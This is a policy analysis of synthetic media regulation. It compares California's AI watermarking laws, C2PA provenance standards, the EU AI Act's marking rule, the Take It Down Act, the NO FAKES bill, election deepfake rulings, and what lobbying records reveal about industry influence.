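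The best argument for the ban is that a few hosts supply many developers. If Hugging Face required watermarks, the default version of many models would have them, and people who build small apps often use the default. The ban would do little to stop a determined abuser, who can keep an unmarked copy downloaded in 2026 or find one on a foreign site. It also gives companies whose models run only on their own servers an advantage over competitors who publish their models, because it puts no burden on the former. Microsoft has interests on both sides, because it sells access to closed models and owns GitHub.

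### The reasons for removing the threshold

The Senate committee's analysis gives two reasons for extending the law to small developers. The change would cover people who "download and modify open-source systems". Senator Josh Becker, the bill's author, also said that current provenance standards cost little to implement compared with developing a model.

SB 942 did leave the gap he wanted to close. Someone could download an open model, remove its watermark and run a website with 900,000 monthly users without having to mark its output. A threshold based on users also makes little sense for a model that people download, because nobody counts their use of it at home. And the operator of a large service could split it between several websites to keep each one below the threshold.

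But "download and modify" describes more people than the text covers. The text applies only to developers whose systems are publicly accessible, so a man who removes the watermark and makes sexual deepfakes of a colleague on his own computer is not a covered provider. The change matters for small apps and websites. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that apps built on other companies' models often lack marks. This supports the view that the gap lies with such apps, although it does not show how many deceptive images they produce.

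A narrower rule could have applied to anyone, of any size, who removes the marking function from a model and then offers the result to the public. It would have fitted the committee's reason more closely and would not have affected developers who had removed nothing. But many open models never had a marking function, so an operator could avoid marks by starting with one of those. Removing the threshold covers that case, but it also covers everyone else.

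Becker's argument about cost uses the wrong comparison. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million developing an image model and $100,000 marking its output. Marking adds 0.5% to the cost. If someone else fine-tunes that model for $500 and spends $5,000 on marking, the marking costs her ten times as much as the fine-tuning. She didn't pay for the original model, so its cost doesn't show whether she can afford to mark her output. The committee wanted to cover developers like her, who avoid the cost of developing a model by downloading and modifying an existing one.

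The conclusion could still be right. If free software and a link to someone else's verification tool reduce compliance to an afternoon's work, even a hobbyist can manage it. That depends on how much money and time a small developer would need, and neither privacy committee's analysis estimates either. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), looked at costs to the state, as is its job. It expected that covering more developers could lead to more court cases, but could not say how many.

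### How "industry standards" can favour the people who write them

SB 942 already required marks to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards, as the Assembly committee's 2025 analysis shows. Becker nonetheless presented SB 1000's requirement that marks fit "widely recognized industry standards" as filling a gap in the earlier law. SB 1000 also adds the word "interoperable", which may even leave slightly more room for a company with its own technology.

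A less noticeable change, to the definition of provenance data, matters more. The Act used to define it as any data in a file whose purpose was to verify the file's origin, authenticity or history. The new definition counts only information in a format compatible with "widely adopted specifications" from "an established standards-setting body". Under AB 2713, which the governor signed the same day, large platforms need not do anything about data that does not fit such specifications, according to the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes. A developer who relies only on a new watermark that works with nobody else's system therefore breaks the law, even if the watermark is excellent, and YouTube has no duty to look for it.

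The legislature wrote in its findings that the law should be "technologically agnostic", but in practice C2PA is the leading candidate. IPTC's format for AI images is an alternative, but it is an ordinary metadata field that anyone can edit.

Under this wording, platforms have no duty to read a new format until it is widely adopted, and developers have little reason to adopt it until platforms read it. The legislature has also given up some control over its rule, because the law's practical meaning can change without a vote when a standards body revises its specification. Companies on the body's committees will know about the revision first, so they can object while it is still a draft and have their products ready when it comes out.

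C2PA's *Membership* page lists eleven companies and organisations on its steering committee: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and the authentication vendor Truepic. Most of them make image generators, run large platforms or sell cameras, so rules that refer to industry standards also apply to them. Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic founded the project with the chip designers Arm and Intel, according to the membership agreement published by the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that houses it. Steering and general members must also join the Linux Foundation and sign a sponsorship agreement. The student with the botanical drawings is unlikely to pay for a seat, and no organisation on the steering committee has the job of representing people like her.

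The membership list shows who would have the opportunity to bend the standard in their favour, but none of this shows that they have done so. Companies that build image generators and platforms know most about how to mark files, and a committee without them would probably produce a specification that nobody used.

### Getting onto the trust list

Anyone can attach a C2PA record to a file. Being recognised as a trustworthy signer takes more work, because verification software checks for a certificate from a certification authority on C2PA's trust list. A certification authority is a company that verifies a signer's identity and issues a digital certificate for their signing key.

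Until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to join an interim list, according to *Getting a signing certificate*, a guide from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. Existing certificates keep working until they expire, but new signers must go through a conformance programme.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* tells applicants to document their product's security architecture, including the systems it relies on. C2PA then has the product vetted and may ask for proof that the signing key sits in secure hardware. The developer can get a certificate from an authority on the official list only after these steps.

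Two companies that sell certificates describe the effort of C2PA conformance differently. DigiCert (2026), a general member of C2PA, warns that free code is only a beginning and compares conformance to product certification, with a technical evaluation and a legal process. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove offers free certificates from his company, SSL.com, even to developers working alone. DigiCert gains if customers think the work is too hard to do themselves, and SSL.com gains if they think it is easy to start. Both can be right about the facts. According to C2PA's description, an evaluation is necessary, so a free certificate removes the fee but not the paperwork. SSL.com could also start charging later.

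California's Act does not mention the trust list. A small developer could sign files with a certificate she made herself and argue that they comply with the C2PA format. But a platform that must "reliably" indicate where content came from may show only records from trusted signers, because otherwise a fraudster could sign a fake in a camera maker's name. The public would then see no label on the developer's pictures, even though she had met her duty under the law.

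Signing also suits closed models, which run on a company's own servers, much better than downloadable ones. The company can keep the private key on its servers and sign each picture before sending it out. The developer of a downloadable model cannot include a key, because anyone who downloaded the model could extract it and sign whatever they liked, so each person who runs the model would need a separate certificate. The advantage for closed models may be unintended, since it results from relying on secret keys, which also make signatures hard to forge.

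Open models can use a watermark instead, but Google owns what is probably the most widely used hidden watermark, SynthID, and a smaller developer needs Google's cooperation to apply it. The Act requires each provider to let the public check files for its marks, but not to let competitors add those marks to their own files. The Act's definition of provenance data mentions a standards body, but its requirement that a developer's marks meet "widely recognized industry standards" does not. If a court treated SynthID as such a standard because it is so widely used, Google would gain an advantage without having to negotiate with anyone. This would matter less if an open standard also satisfied the Act.

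### The case for a common standard

Becker replies to these worries that marks are useless if nobody can read them. Platforms will not build a separate reader for every small image generator. Without a common format, a developer could fully comply with the law using a mark that never reaches viewers. The platform audits support him, since some missing labels resulted from mismatched formats.

The C2PA standard is also more open than most private technology. The specification is public, and the code for reading and writing records is free. According to C2PA (2025), any organisation running a certification authority can join the trust list if it meets the published requirements. This openness helps small developers, because the third-party verification option in SB 1000 would be almost useless if each company's marks needed a separate detector.

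I don't expect a law that sets no standard to help small developers, because a large company's private format would probably become the default anyway. Google could persuade platforms to read SynthID without legislation, which a student could not do for her own watermark.

WITNESS found a mismatch between the Act and the common standard it relies on. The Act treats cropping, resizing and changing a file's format as minor modifications, so an AI tool that does only these things need not add a mark. But even a small crop breaks a C2PA signature. WITNESS reported that this is one of the most common ways files lose their provenance data, and asked the legislature to require AI tools that crop a marked picture to attach a new record linked to the old one, which the C2PA format allows. The enacted text has no such requirement. Adding it would have required some engineering work from developers,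 but it would have preserved marks that other developers had already paid to create.

### How the EU's rule differs

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to small developers from the start. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate synthetic images, video, audio or text have had to make the output detectable in a machine-readable format. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. California did not give the small developers it added to its mandate in September the four extra months that the EU gave existing developers of any size.

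The EU rule also leaves more room for arguments about cost. Marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the cost of implementation and the state of the art. A small developer can therefore argue that an expensive watermark is too much to ask, but she has to work out what would be enough.

The European Commission's code of practice, published in June 2026, is meant to help with that. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that does not sign can show compliance in another way. The code carries some of the risks of an industry standard, because large companies can send more staff to drafting meetings and a regulator may come to treat its methods as the norm. Unlike C2PA's specification, though, the code comes from a public authority that is accountable for it.

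Open-source systems are exempt from much of the AI Act, but not from Article 50. According to GitHub, the code lets developers of open models do their part by describing good practice in their documentation for later users. GitHub wanted California to copy this approach, so it had a reason to present the code favourably. The approach costs developers little and is realistic about what they can control, but it does not stop later users from ignoring the documentation. Article 50 places duties on those who provide or use AI systems, and has no equivalent of California's ban on hosting unmarked models.

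The EU and California differ most in their penalties. The EU's maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with a turnover of €200,000 could owe at most €6,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion. California sets the same $5,000 per violation for both. If a court counts one violation a day, a year of violations would cost $1.825 million. That would ruin the start-up but equals less than ten minutes of the larger company's turnover.

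## Platform liability, likeness rights and election deepfake laws

A law that requires marking generated pictures applies to all of them, even harmless ones, while laws on removal and liability apply only when someone objects to a particular file. The burden of removal and liability laws depends on who may object, how much they must prove and what a platform risks by refusing to remove the file. American legislators have tried several designs, each meant to protect a different kind of victim.

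| Law | Content | Who can invoke it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, real or AI-made | The person depicted asks the platform, and the FTC penalises platforms that fail to act | In force |
| NO FAKES bill | Realistic copies of any person's voice or likeness | That person, heirs, licensees and certain record companies | Stalled in the Senate |
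| California's AB 2839 | Deceptive election content likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result | Anyone who receives the content | Struck down in August 2025 |

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the covered platforms as websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content. FTC guidance also mentions messaging and gaming services, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. The Act sets no minimum platform size and covers non-profit services, but it excludes email and internet access providers.

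A victim has to sign her removal request, say where the image is, give her contact details and state that she believes in good faith that she did not consent, but she doesn't have to prove it. In *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC suggests that platforms give each request a number and send the victim updates.

The agency has opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. It has also sent warning letters and promised to enforce the duty "vigorously", according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026). Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement* names Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, TikTok and X among the letters' recipients. These companies have lawyers and reputations to protect. The duty will be harder to enforce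 against sites that host such images on purpose, especially if they operate from abroad.

Letters and complaints don't show whether platforms remove images faster. A direct test would be to repeat the 2024 audit in which X removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual.

The main objection concerns false complaints. The Act has no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for a dishonest request. It also protects a platform from lawsuits if it removes a lawful image in good faith. A platform can therefore lose $53,088 for wrongly leaving an image up but faces no penalty under the Act for wrongly taking one down. Someone could harass an adult performer by reporting her lawful videos, and a moderator would have two days to decide whether to believe the complaint.

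Defenders can reply that a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. If a platform had to investigate before removing an image, other users could copy it in the meantime. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so a politician can't validly use it against an ordinary parody in which everyone is clothed, although President Trump's remark about using the Act himself worried the EFF. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson presents the law mainly as protection for families and children, and the FTC (2026) quotes him as saying that "in the age of AI, anyone can be targeted".

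These replies justify quick removal but not the lack of safeguards afterwards. Congress could add a penalty for knowingly false requests and a right of appeal without changing the 48-hour limit. An appeal modeled on the copyright procedure would give each side the other's contact details, so in a case of sexual abuse, a violent former partner could learn where the victim lives.

Small services object to the deadline for acting on complaints because a forum with two volunteer moderators gets the same amount of time as Meta, even if both volunteers are away for the weekend. But the duty begins only when somebody complains, so a small forum will usually get few requests and can comply by checking one email account every day. If small sites were exempt, abusers would also know to post there. The deadline probably burdens volunteers more per user, but it is hard to see how Meta would gain from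 it.

### What the NO FAKES bill would create

The NO FAKES bill (S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House) covers far more content. It would give every person a property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Manatt traces it to a 2023 discussion draft, followed by bills in 2024 and 2025. According to the encyclopedia entry *No Fakes Act*, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law in July 2024 because it considered existing protection inadequate and inconsistent.

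The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the 2026 version on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. The U.S. Senate's record of the *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026* (2026) lists 16 sponsors, eight from each party. But Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, while Alex Padilla pointed to the obligations on platforms.

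On 30 September, Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor, Raw Story reported in *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One objection is enough to stop a request for unanimous consent, so this does not show that most senators oppose the bill. Cruz's own Take It Down Act once failed in the same way when Senator Cory Booker objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*.

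The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the sponsors' substitute text, defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. Human impressions and crude cartoons fall outside this definition.

**Licensing.** A living person cannot sell the right, and creditors cannot take it in bankruptcy. She can license it, exclusively or not, for up to ten years at a time. She must sign a written licence that describes the intended uses in reasonable detail. A child's licence can last at most five years, ends at 18 and needs a court's approval. These limits don't apply to licences under a collective bargaining agreement that deals with replicas, so a performers' union could negotiate different terms. After a licence ends, a film studio may keep using a replica it has already put in a film, as long as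 it follows the licence's terms.

When a person dies, the right passes to their heirs, who can sell it. It lasts ten years after the death, and the owner can renew it for five years at a time if there was authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. Keeping a recording on sale counts as use. If a singer dies in 2030 and her albums stay available, the owner could renew twelve times and keep the right until 2100. If a schoolteacher dies the same year, there would normally be no public use to justify a renewal, so her family would lose the right in 2040.

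Anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica available to the public could be liable. A platform is liable only if it has received a proper notice or court order, or has deliberately avoided receiving one. Makers of AI tools are liable only for products aimed at copying specific people without permission. For example, a company that advertises a clone of one singer's voice could owe damages. The maker of a general voice generator could not, an exemption that benefits small developers as much as OpenAI and Google.

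An individual who posts a replica owes at least $5,000 in damages per work. A platform that has tried in good faith to follow the procedures owes at least $25,000. A platform that has not tried owes $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work, a limit it reaches after 150 displays. Victims can instead claim their actual losses and the violator's profits if these are higher, and courts can add punitive damages for deliberate violations.

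The bill excludes replicas in genuine news reports, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It also excludes documentary and biographical uses, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. Libraries, archives and non-profit colleges have separate exemptions. The exclusions for speech don't cover sexually explicit replicas.

A label saying "made with AI" is no defence. This makes sense for a sexual deepfake, since a label does little for the victim. For a song, it means the right protects a singer's control over their voice, including its commercial value, as well as listeners who might mistake the clone for the singer.

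### One complaint on a large platform and a small forum

Suppose a comedian makes a video in which an AI clone of a famous singer apologises for her ticket prices. He labels it an AI parody in the caption and posts it on a platform with a billion users and on a comedy forum that two volunteers run for 10,000 members. The singer's record company complains to both.

The bill lets a company with an exclusive recording contract send notices and sue, so the company's notice doesn't need the singer's signature. The company can sign the notice electronically. It must identify the video and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies.

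If the large platform expects to earn $5 from the video, it has little financial reason to leave it up, because it would owe at least $25,000 if a court later decided that the video wasn't parody. Even ignoring legal fees, the platform would have to be more than 99.98% sure of winning for the $5 to be worth the risk. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed that something was not a replica, but that doesn't help here because the video obviously contains one and the dispute is about whether it is parody.

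The volunteers have even less reason to take the risk, since they earn nothing from the video and can't afford a lawyer. Both sites will probably remove it.

The volunteers must also block later uploads that match the removed file's digital fingerprint. The bill allows a simple cryptographic hash for this, which free software can calculate, so the volunteers can meet the minimum without buying anything. But an altered copy, such as one trimmed by a second, has a different hash and will not be blocked. The record company must then send another notice, and a volunteer must read it.

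The large platform can do better with technology it already has. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, the system that finds copyrighted material on YouTube, or about 5 cents for each of two billion users. If the forum paid $12,000 for a commercial matching service, it would spend $1.20 per member each year. In 2025, YouTube also began offering creators a tool that looks for AI copies of their faces. YouTube would have to invent little to comply with a rule about replicas, while a competitor that wanted equally good matching would have to build or rent it.

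This advantage comes partly from the rule and partly from the number of complaints. A forum that receives one notice a year can comply with a hash and an hour's work. A growing video site with a million users may receive too many notices to review by hand before it has enough revenue to pay for better software. The rule is therefore more likely to protect YouTube from competition from the video site than from the comedy forum.

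The bill also has a registration requirement that small services could miss. A site devoted mainly to users' uploads must register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. If it doesn't register within 90 days, the bill presumes that it has not made a good-faith effort, which exposes it to the $750,000 maximum. Volunteers running a small site could answer that they never received a valid notice, because they had no agent to receive it. A court would have to decide whether they had avoided notices on purpose or had never heard of the law.

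### How the comedian can get the video back

In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, Blackburn's office presents the counter-notice as better protection for free speech. The counter-notice gives the comedian a way to object, but he must do more than the record company did.

A satirist who contests the removal of his video must sign a counter-notice on paper in front of a notary. He must explain under penalty of perjury why the video is lawful, give his address and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. If the platform decides to restore the video, it must send his counter-notice to the company that filed the original notice. A satirist who works anonymously would have to give up his anonymity. He might lose it even if he doesn't respond, because the company can get a subpoena for his identity from a court clerk by filing its notice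 and a sworn statement of purpose.

The platform may then restore the video, but it doesn't have to. If it does, it must wait at least 14 days, and the video stays down if the company sues in the meantime. A large platform could automate forwarding the documents, counting the days and watching for a lawsuit. The volunteers would have to do this themselves, so they may prefer to leave the video down.

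The bill is tougher on dishonest complaints than copyright law. A company that sends a notice without considering in good faith whether the video is parody owes at least $25,000. Copyright law sets no minimum payment for false notices, and a person whose video disappears for two weeks may struggle to prove any financial loss. That minimum could persuade a lawyer to take the comedian's case. It would also make companies more careful about sending thousands of automatic notices, since each false one could cost them as much as a well-run platform would owe for leaving up a replica.

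### What copyright takedowns suggest about mistakes

Copyright takedowns provide the closest measured comparison. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. About 4% targeted material that clearly did not match the work the sender wanted to protect. Roughly 28% had features that raised questions about their validity, but some of those requests may still have been correct, so 28% is not an error rate.

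YouTube reported that copyright owners made more than 700 million claims through Content ID in the first half of 2021, and that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them. Uploaders won about 60% of those disputes, which comes to roughly 2 million mistaken claims. The true number could be higher, because some people don't know they can dispute a claim or are afraid to try. Most Content ID claims leave the video online and send its advertising income to the copyright owner, so a mistake does less harm to speech than a removal would.

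The error rate for replica claims could be higher or lower than for copyright claims. A singer usually knows whether she gave permission, while ownership of an old recording can be hard to trace. But software that recognises a voice can't tell whether a joke is parody, and a dishonest person could report a genuine recording as a replica. A politician caught taking a bribe on video, for example, might say that AI made the footage. The platform would have to choose between an uploader it doesn't know and a named complainant who may sue.

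If one complaint in 25 were plainly wrong, as in the copyright sample, a platform that received 100,000 complaints a year would get 4,000 plainly wrong ones. It could catch some by reviewing them, but with $5 of revenue at stake against $25,000 of damages, it has little reason to pay for the review.

### Does the likeness right protect ordinary people?

Senator Marsha Blackburn says the NO FAKES bill is for "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists (Office of Representative Maria Salazar, *Salazar, Dean, Blackburn, Coons, Bipartisan Colleagues Reintroduce NO FAKES Act*, 2026). There is a good case for her claim. In 2024, a fake recording circulated in which a Maryland high school principal seemed to make racist remarks. The Take It Down Act would not cover such a recording because it isn't sexual. Under the NO FAKES bill, the principal could have it removed without showing that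 his voice had any market value.

Most people can't show how much money they lost when someone impersonated them, but minimum damages of $5,000 and the prospect of recovering legal fees might make a case affordable. The ban on selling the right during a person's lifetime also protects a young musician who would otherwise sign it away permanently in her first contract.

The EFF argues in *Tell Congress* (2026) that the bill creates "a broad property right in someone's look, voice, and general style" instead of focusing on real privacy harms. The EFF is wrong about style, at least if the courts follow the bill's definition of a replica, because a song that merely sounds like a singer's work is not a replica of her voice. The bill's text gives more support to the EFF's complaint about property.

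The principal would lose hardly any protection if the right were stripped of every feature that makes it a commercial asset. Without exclusive licences, renewals for up to 70 years after death and lawsuits by record companies, he could still have the fake recording removed and sue the person who posted it. His children could still act for the first ten years after his death.

Record companies would lose a good deal. The bill lets a company sue over a replica of a recording artist if it has the artist's exclusive services or an exclusive licence to distribute even one of her recordings. Film studios have no equivalent clause, although they can become right holders by obtaining a licence. The renewal rule also favours people whose work remains on sale. Coincidental resemblance is a defence if a synthetic character looks like an unknown person, but not if it looks like a celebrity whose face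 has commercial value.

Supporters could say that these features help performers too. A session singer may be unable to pursue hundreds of clones, while her record company has staff who look for copied music. An exclusive licence can be worth more to her than permission that anyone can buy. If the singer authorised the clone, the company can't use this bill to stop it, although her contract might prohibit it.

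That defence justifies company lawsuits better than it justifies renewals. A musician might reasonably want her family to control her voice for ten years. But protection from impersonation doesn't easily explain why a corporation should own it in the sixtieth year, or why that ownership should depend on whether an album is still on sale. The core of the bill protects ordinary people, but the long renewals mostly preserve licensing rights for estates and entertainment companies.

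The right to license could also expose ordinary people to new risks. A photo app might put a replica licence in its terms and ask users to accept it with a click. The bill requires a signature and a reasonably specific description, which would rule out the vaguest clauses, but an electronic signature may count, and few people read what they sign. The bill also limits licences to ten years, which is still a long time for someone who only wanted one edited picture.

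### Election deepfakes and the officeholder's interest

In election deepfake laws, the incumbent may be the politician who votes for the rule. California passed two such laws in 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election. AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election material.

Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts. He did not decide whether it also violated free speech rights, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The institute represents Christopher Kohls, who makes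 political parody videos and challenged both laws.

Congress has more freedom here than California because it can make exceptions to Section 230. The NO FAKES bill would do this by classifying its provisions as intellectual property law, which Section 230 does not override.

Later that month, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on free-speech grounds. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The judge accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the fake calls in President Biden's voice. But he found that the law restricted too much speech, was too vague and favoured some viewpoints over others.

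The finding on viewpoints bears most directly on incumbency because the law punished deceptive content likely to harm a candidate but not content that flattered one. On the judge's reading, a fake video of a governor rescuing a child from a flood would have been legal, while a fake of the same governor ignoring the child could have led to a lawsuit. Candidates could also post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer. Satirists had to add one too, which the judge thought would "kill the joke".

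These rules protected challengers as well as officeholders. A fake could even hurt an unknown challenger more, because voters know little else about her. But officeholders may benefit more from the rules, because they have a record to attack and they or their allies often control the agencies that enforce the law. The text of the rules alone doesn't show which group benefits more.

Kohls's parody of Vice President Kamala Harris can't have prompted AB 2839, because a legislator introduced the bill in February and Kohls posted the video in July, according to the Los Angeles Times, *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom did cite the video when he signed the bill, and it is often part of the case against him. Kohls's lawyers claim more narrowly that the legislature worked with Newsom's office to replace an exception for satire with the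 disclaimer rule. If drafts and messages confirmed this, they would show that an officeholder influenced a specific clause. Newsom's office told Fortune (2024) that the laws protected democracy and that satire remained "alive and well in California".

Hawaii tried more neutral wording. Its law banned the reckless distribution of deceptive election media if this risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, so a fake that flattered a candidate could also violate it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii still struck it down in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* on 30 January 2026, three days before its restrictions were due to resume for the election year.

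The judge observed that no candidate was likely to sue over a fake that helped them, so enforcement would probably be one-sided even though the law's wording was neutral. One of the plaintiffs, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled". The governor appoints the state's attorney general, one of the officials who could have prosecuted her. State lawyers argued that the law did not cover her pictures but never promised not to enforce it against her.

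In the Hawaii case, the court also found a compelling interest, though it noted that the record did not show whether legislators had considered any deepfake that affected an election. The studies before the court did not clearly support the link the legislature had drawn between such deepfakes and electoral violence. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

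Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes remains enforceable. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused Representative Mary Franson's request to suspend it because she had waited 16 months after it passed, according to Bloomberg Law. This part of the ruling does not settle whether the ban is constitutional.

### The case for election deepfake laws

The judges who rejected these laws thought that states should rely on narrower tools, such as defamation suits, fact-checking and public education. Defenders of the laws raise the serious objection that defamation suits take too long. A candidate targeted by a convincing fake on the Sunday before a Tuesday election can't finish a case before the vote, and a ruling in her favor a year later won't lead to a new election.

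Fact-checks are faster, but in the experiments by Hameleers and colleagues they did not repair the politicians' reputations. California's expert similarly told the court that such fakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. The judge held that California had not shown that such alternatives would fail. Strict scrutiny puts that burden of proof on the state, so the ruling does not establish that the alternatives work.

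*Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) supports AB 2839. The center is a privacy group with no candidate to protect, so the law had support outside the legislature, but its wording is still one-sided.

A narrower law could avoid many of the problems. Mendez suggested limiting AB 2839 to speech that actually causes voter interference, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote. Such a law might cover the fake Biden calls, which urged people to stay home, without restricting Kohls's parody. It would not help a candidate who is shown in a fake confession two days before the election. Legislators could give only that candidate the right to sue, as Mendez also suggested, and require a judge to hear both sides within hours. This would keep the decision away from the attorney general and prevent strangers from suing satirists, but courts might still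 reject it.

The NO FAKES bill could give politicians another way to have election parodies removed. It excludes satire, but a platform has the same financial reason to remove a video after a candidate's notice as after a singer's notice. Even if the parody's creator submits a notarized objection the same day and the platform agrees with him, it must wait at least 14 days before restoring the video. A notice sent in the last two weeks of a campaign could therefore keep a lawful parody off the platform until after the vote.

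## What lobbying records can and cannot show

Public records provide some of the evidence needed to support a charge of capture, but they show who cared about a synthetic media law much more clearly than what those people asked for or whether they got it.

In the United States, organisations that employ lobbyists must report every quarter what they lobbied about and how much they spent. In the EU's rough equivalent, the Transparency Register, organisations name the EU laws they try to influence and give their yearly lobbying costs as a range. Neither system requires organisations to state the position they lobbied for. A company could list the AI Act because it wanted a stricter duty to mark synthetic media or because it wanted no such duty.

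California's records are better at showing who supported or opposed a bill. Before a committee votes, committee staff write an analysis of the bill that lists the organisations for and against it and often quotes their letters. The list depends on who wrote in before the deadline. The full letters are more useful because they contain reasons and requests, but many never become public. Endorsement lists are a poor guide to overall opinion because a bill's sponsors compile them and leave out its opponents.

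### One federal filing, line by line

*Lobbying Report* (2026), a federal filing that Amy Isbell signed on 20 July 2026, mentions the NO FAKES bill. The filer gives its main place of business as Santa Monica, California. It is probably Universal Music Group, which runs its business from that city and has endorsed the bill.

A lobbying firm reports its income from a client on line 12 of the form, while an organisation with its own lobbyists reports its expenses on line 13. Either way, the filer gives only one estimate for the quarter, covering all subjects together.

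Lines 15 and 16 list the subjects. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the NO FAKES bill appear under arts, communications and copyright. The copyright page also lists a dozen other entries, including website blocking, online piracy and the use of rap lyrics as evidence. If a filer with such a list spent $600,000 in a quarter, it might have spent $20,000 or $500,000 on NO FAKES, so the total doesn't show how much it spent on the deepfake bill.

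The form has no line for the filer's position. This filer lists the American Music Fairness Act, which would make radio stations pay performers and record companies, next to the Local Radio Freedom Act, a resolution against such payments. A record company presumably supports the first and opposes the second, but a reader has to know that from other sources.

Line 17 lists the Senate, the House and the Patent and Trademark Office as the bodies the lobbyists contacted. It covers every subject on the page, so the lobbyists may have discussed NO FAKES with the patent office, or only piracy. The bill numbers for the two radio measures on the copyright page also differ from those on the other pages, probably because someone copied them from an old filing.

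Some filings are much vaguer. A second *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 10 August, describes its subject only as "Copyright, communications and consumer protection". A search for NO FAKES would find the first filing and miss this one, even if both filers had lobbied on the bill, so organisations that fill in the form carefully can look more active than those that don't. The August filing gives more detail about its four lobbyists, three of whom list earlier jobs in Congress or the White House, which suggests that they have useful contacts.

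Lobbying records miss much influence. US law counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client, so an executive who occasionally has dinner with a senator will not usually appear by name.

### Why the date matters: AB 3211

A company's recorded position can reverse within months. In April 2024, BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Adobe, objected to AB 3211, a California marking bill that never became law. By late August, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill*, all three companies had written letters supporting it. A critic could say that the software industry was fighting a safety law or getting the law it wanted, depending on whether they looked only at the April record or only at the August one.

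BSA complained about the range of content that needed watermarks, the duty to provide tools for checking them, and a notification and reporting system that it called "unworkable". Legislators then amended the bill several times.

Two letters from a coalition led by TechNet give an idea of what changed. The first, TechNet's *AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), dates from 11 June. The coalition, which included CCIA and NetChoice, objected that the bill required watermarks in text, a technique still at an early stage. Platforms would also have had to let users sign content as human-made, which the coalition thought would mean collecting identity documents. Each violation could have cost $1 million or 5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher.

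TechNet raises none of these complaints in its letter of 26 August, and it thanks the bill's author, Buffy Wicks, for amendments that dealt with some of the coalition's concerns. That doesn't prove every disputed clause had been removed, because the letter covers only "some of our major concerns". But Jackson's summary of the August bill mentions watermarks only for photos, video and audio.

The coalition still opposed the bill. It would have required platforms to label everything users posted, including content from other companies' AI tools, and every new recording device to support provenance data. Developers would also have had to give the state full reports of tests in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. TechNet feared that criminals could use those reports.

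The companies may have changed sides because the bill got better. If nobody could watermark text reliably, dropping that duty helped every developer, including small ones, and did the public little harm. Or the bill may have moved closer to what its new supporters were already doing. Microsoft and Adobe had helped found C2PA, and OpenAI's image generator already attached C2PA metadata. The heaviest remaining duties fell on social networks and camera makers. This second explanation fits OpenAI and Adobe better than Microsoft, which owns the social network LinkedIn.

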